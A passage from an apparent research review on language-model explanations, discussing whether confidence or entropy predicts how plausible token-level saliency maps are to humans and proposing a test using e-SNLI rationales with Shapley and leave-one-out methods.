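The alignment error can also be small when confidence doesn't rise and fall with support across answers, as long as both are close to 100% on nearly every question. Xiong and colleagues note that their judges can't replace human assessment, and that reasoning can look supportive without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

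### The missing test above one billion parameters

None of these experiments directly tests whether entropy predicts token-level plausibility in a model with more than a billion parameters. Brandl and Eberle use human rationales but don't split their results by confidence. Delaunay's overlap scores aren't split by confidence either, and they come from a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The other three studies don't compare marked words with human rationales.

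Delaunay's materials would be enough to run the test. The 4-billion-parameter version of Tev1 classified 93% of 300 e-SNLI pairs correctly, which leaves about 280 texts with human rationales. A sample that size would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17, which is smaller than the average the 2024 study found on tweets. The saliency maps should come from both Shapley values and leave-one-out, because of the problem with redundant words. Shuffled saliency scores and a second calculation that includes the wrong predictions would again serve as checks. On the single consumer graphics card Delaunay used, a Shapley explanation took at most about 3.2 seconds per text for the faster models, so all 300 would take about 15 minutes.
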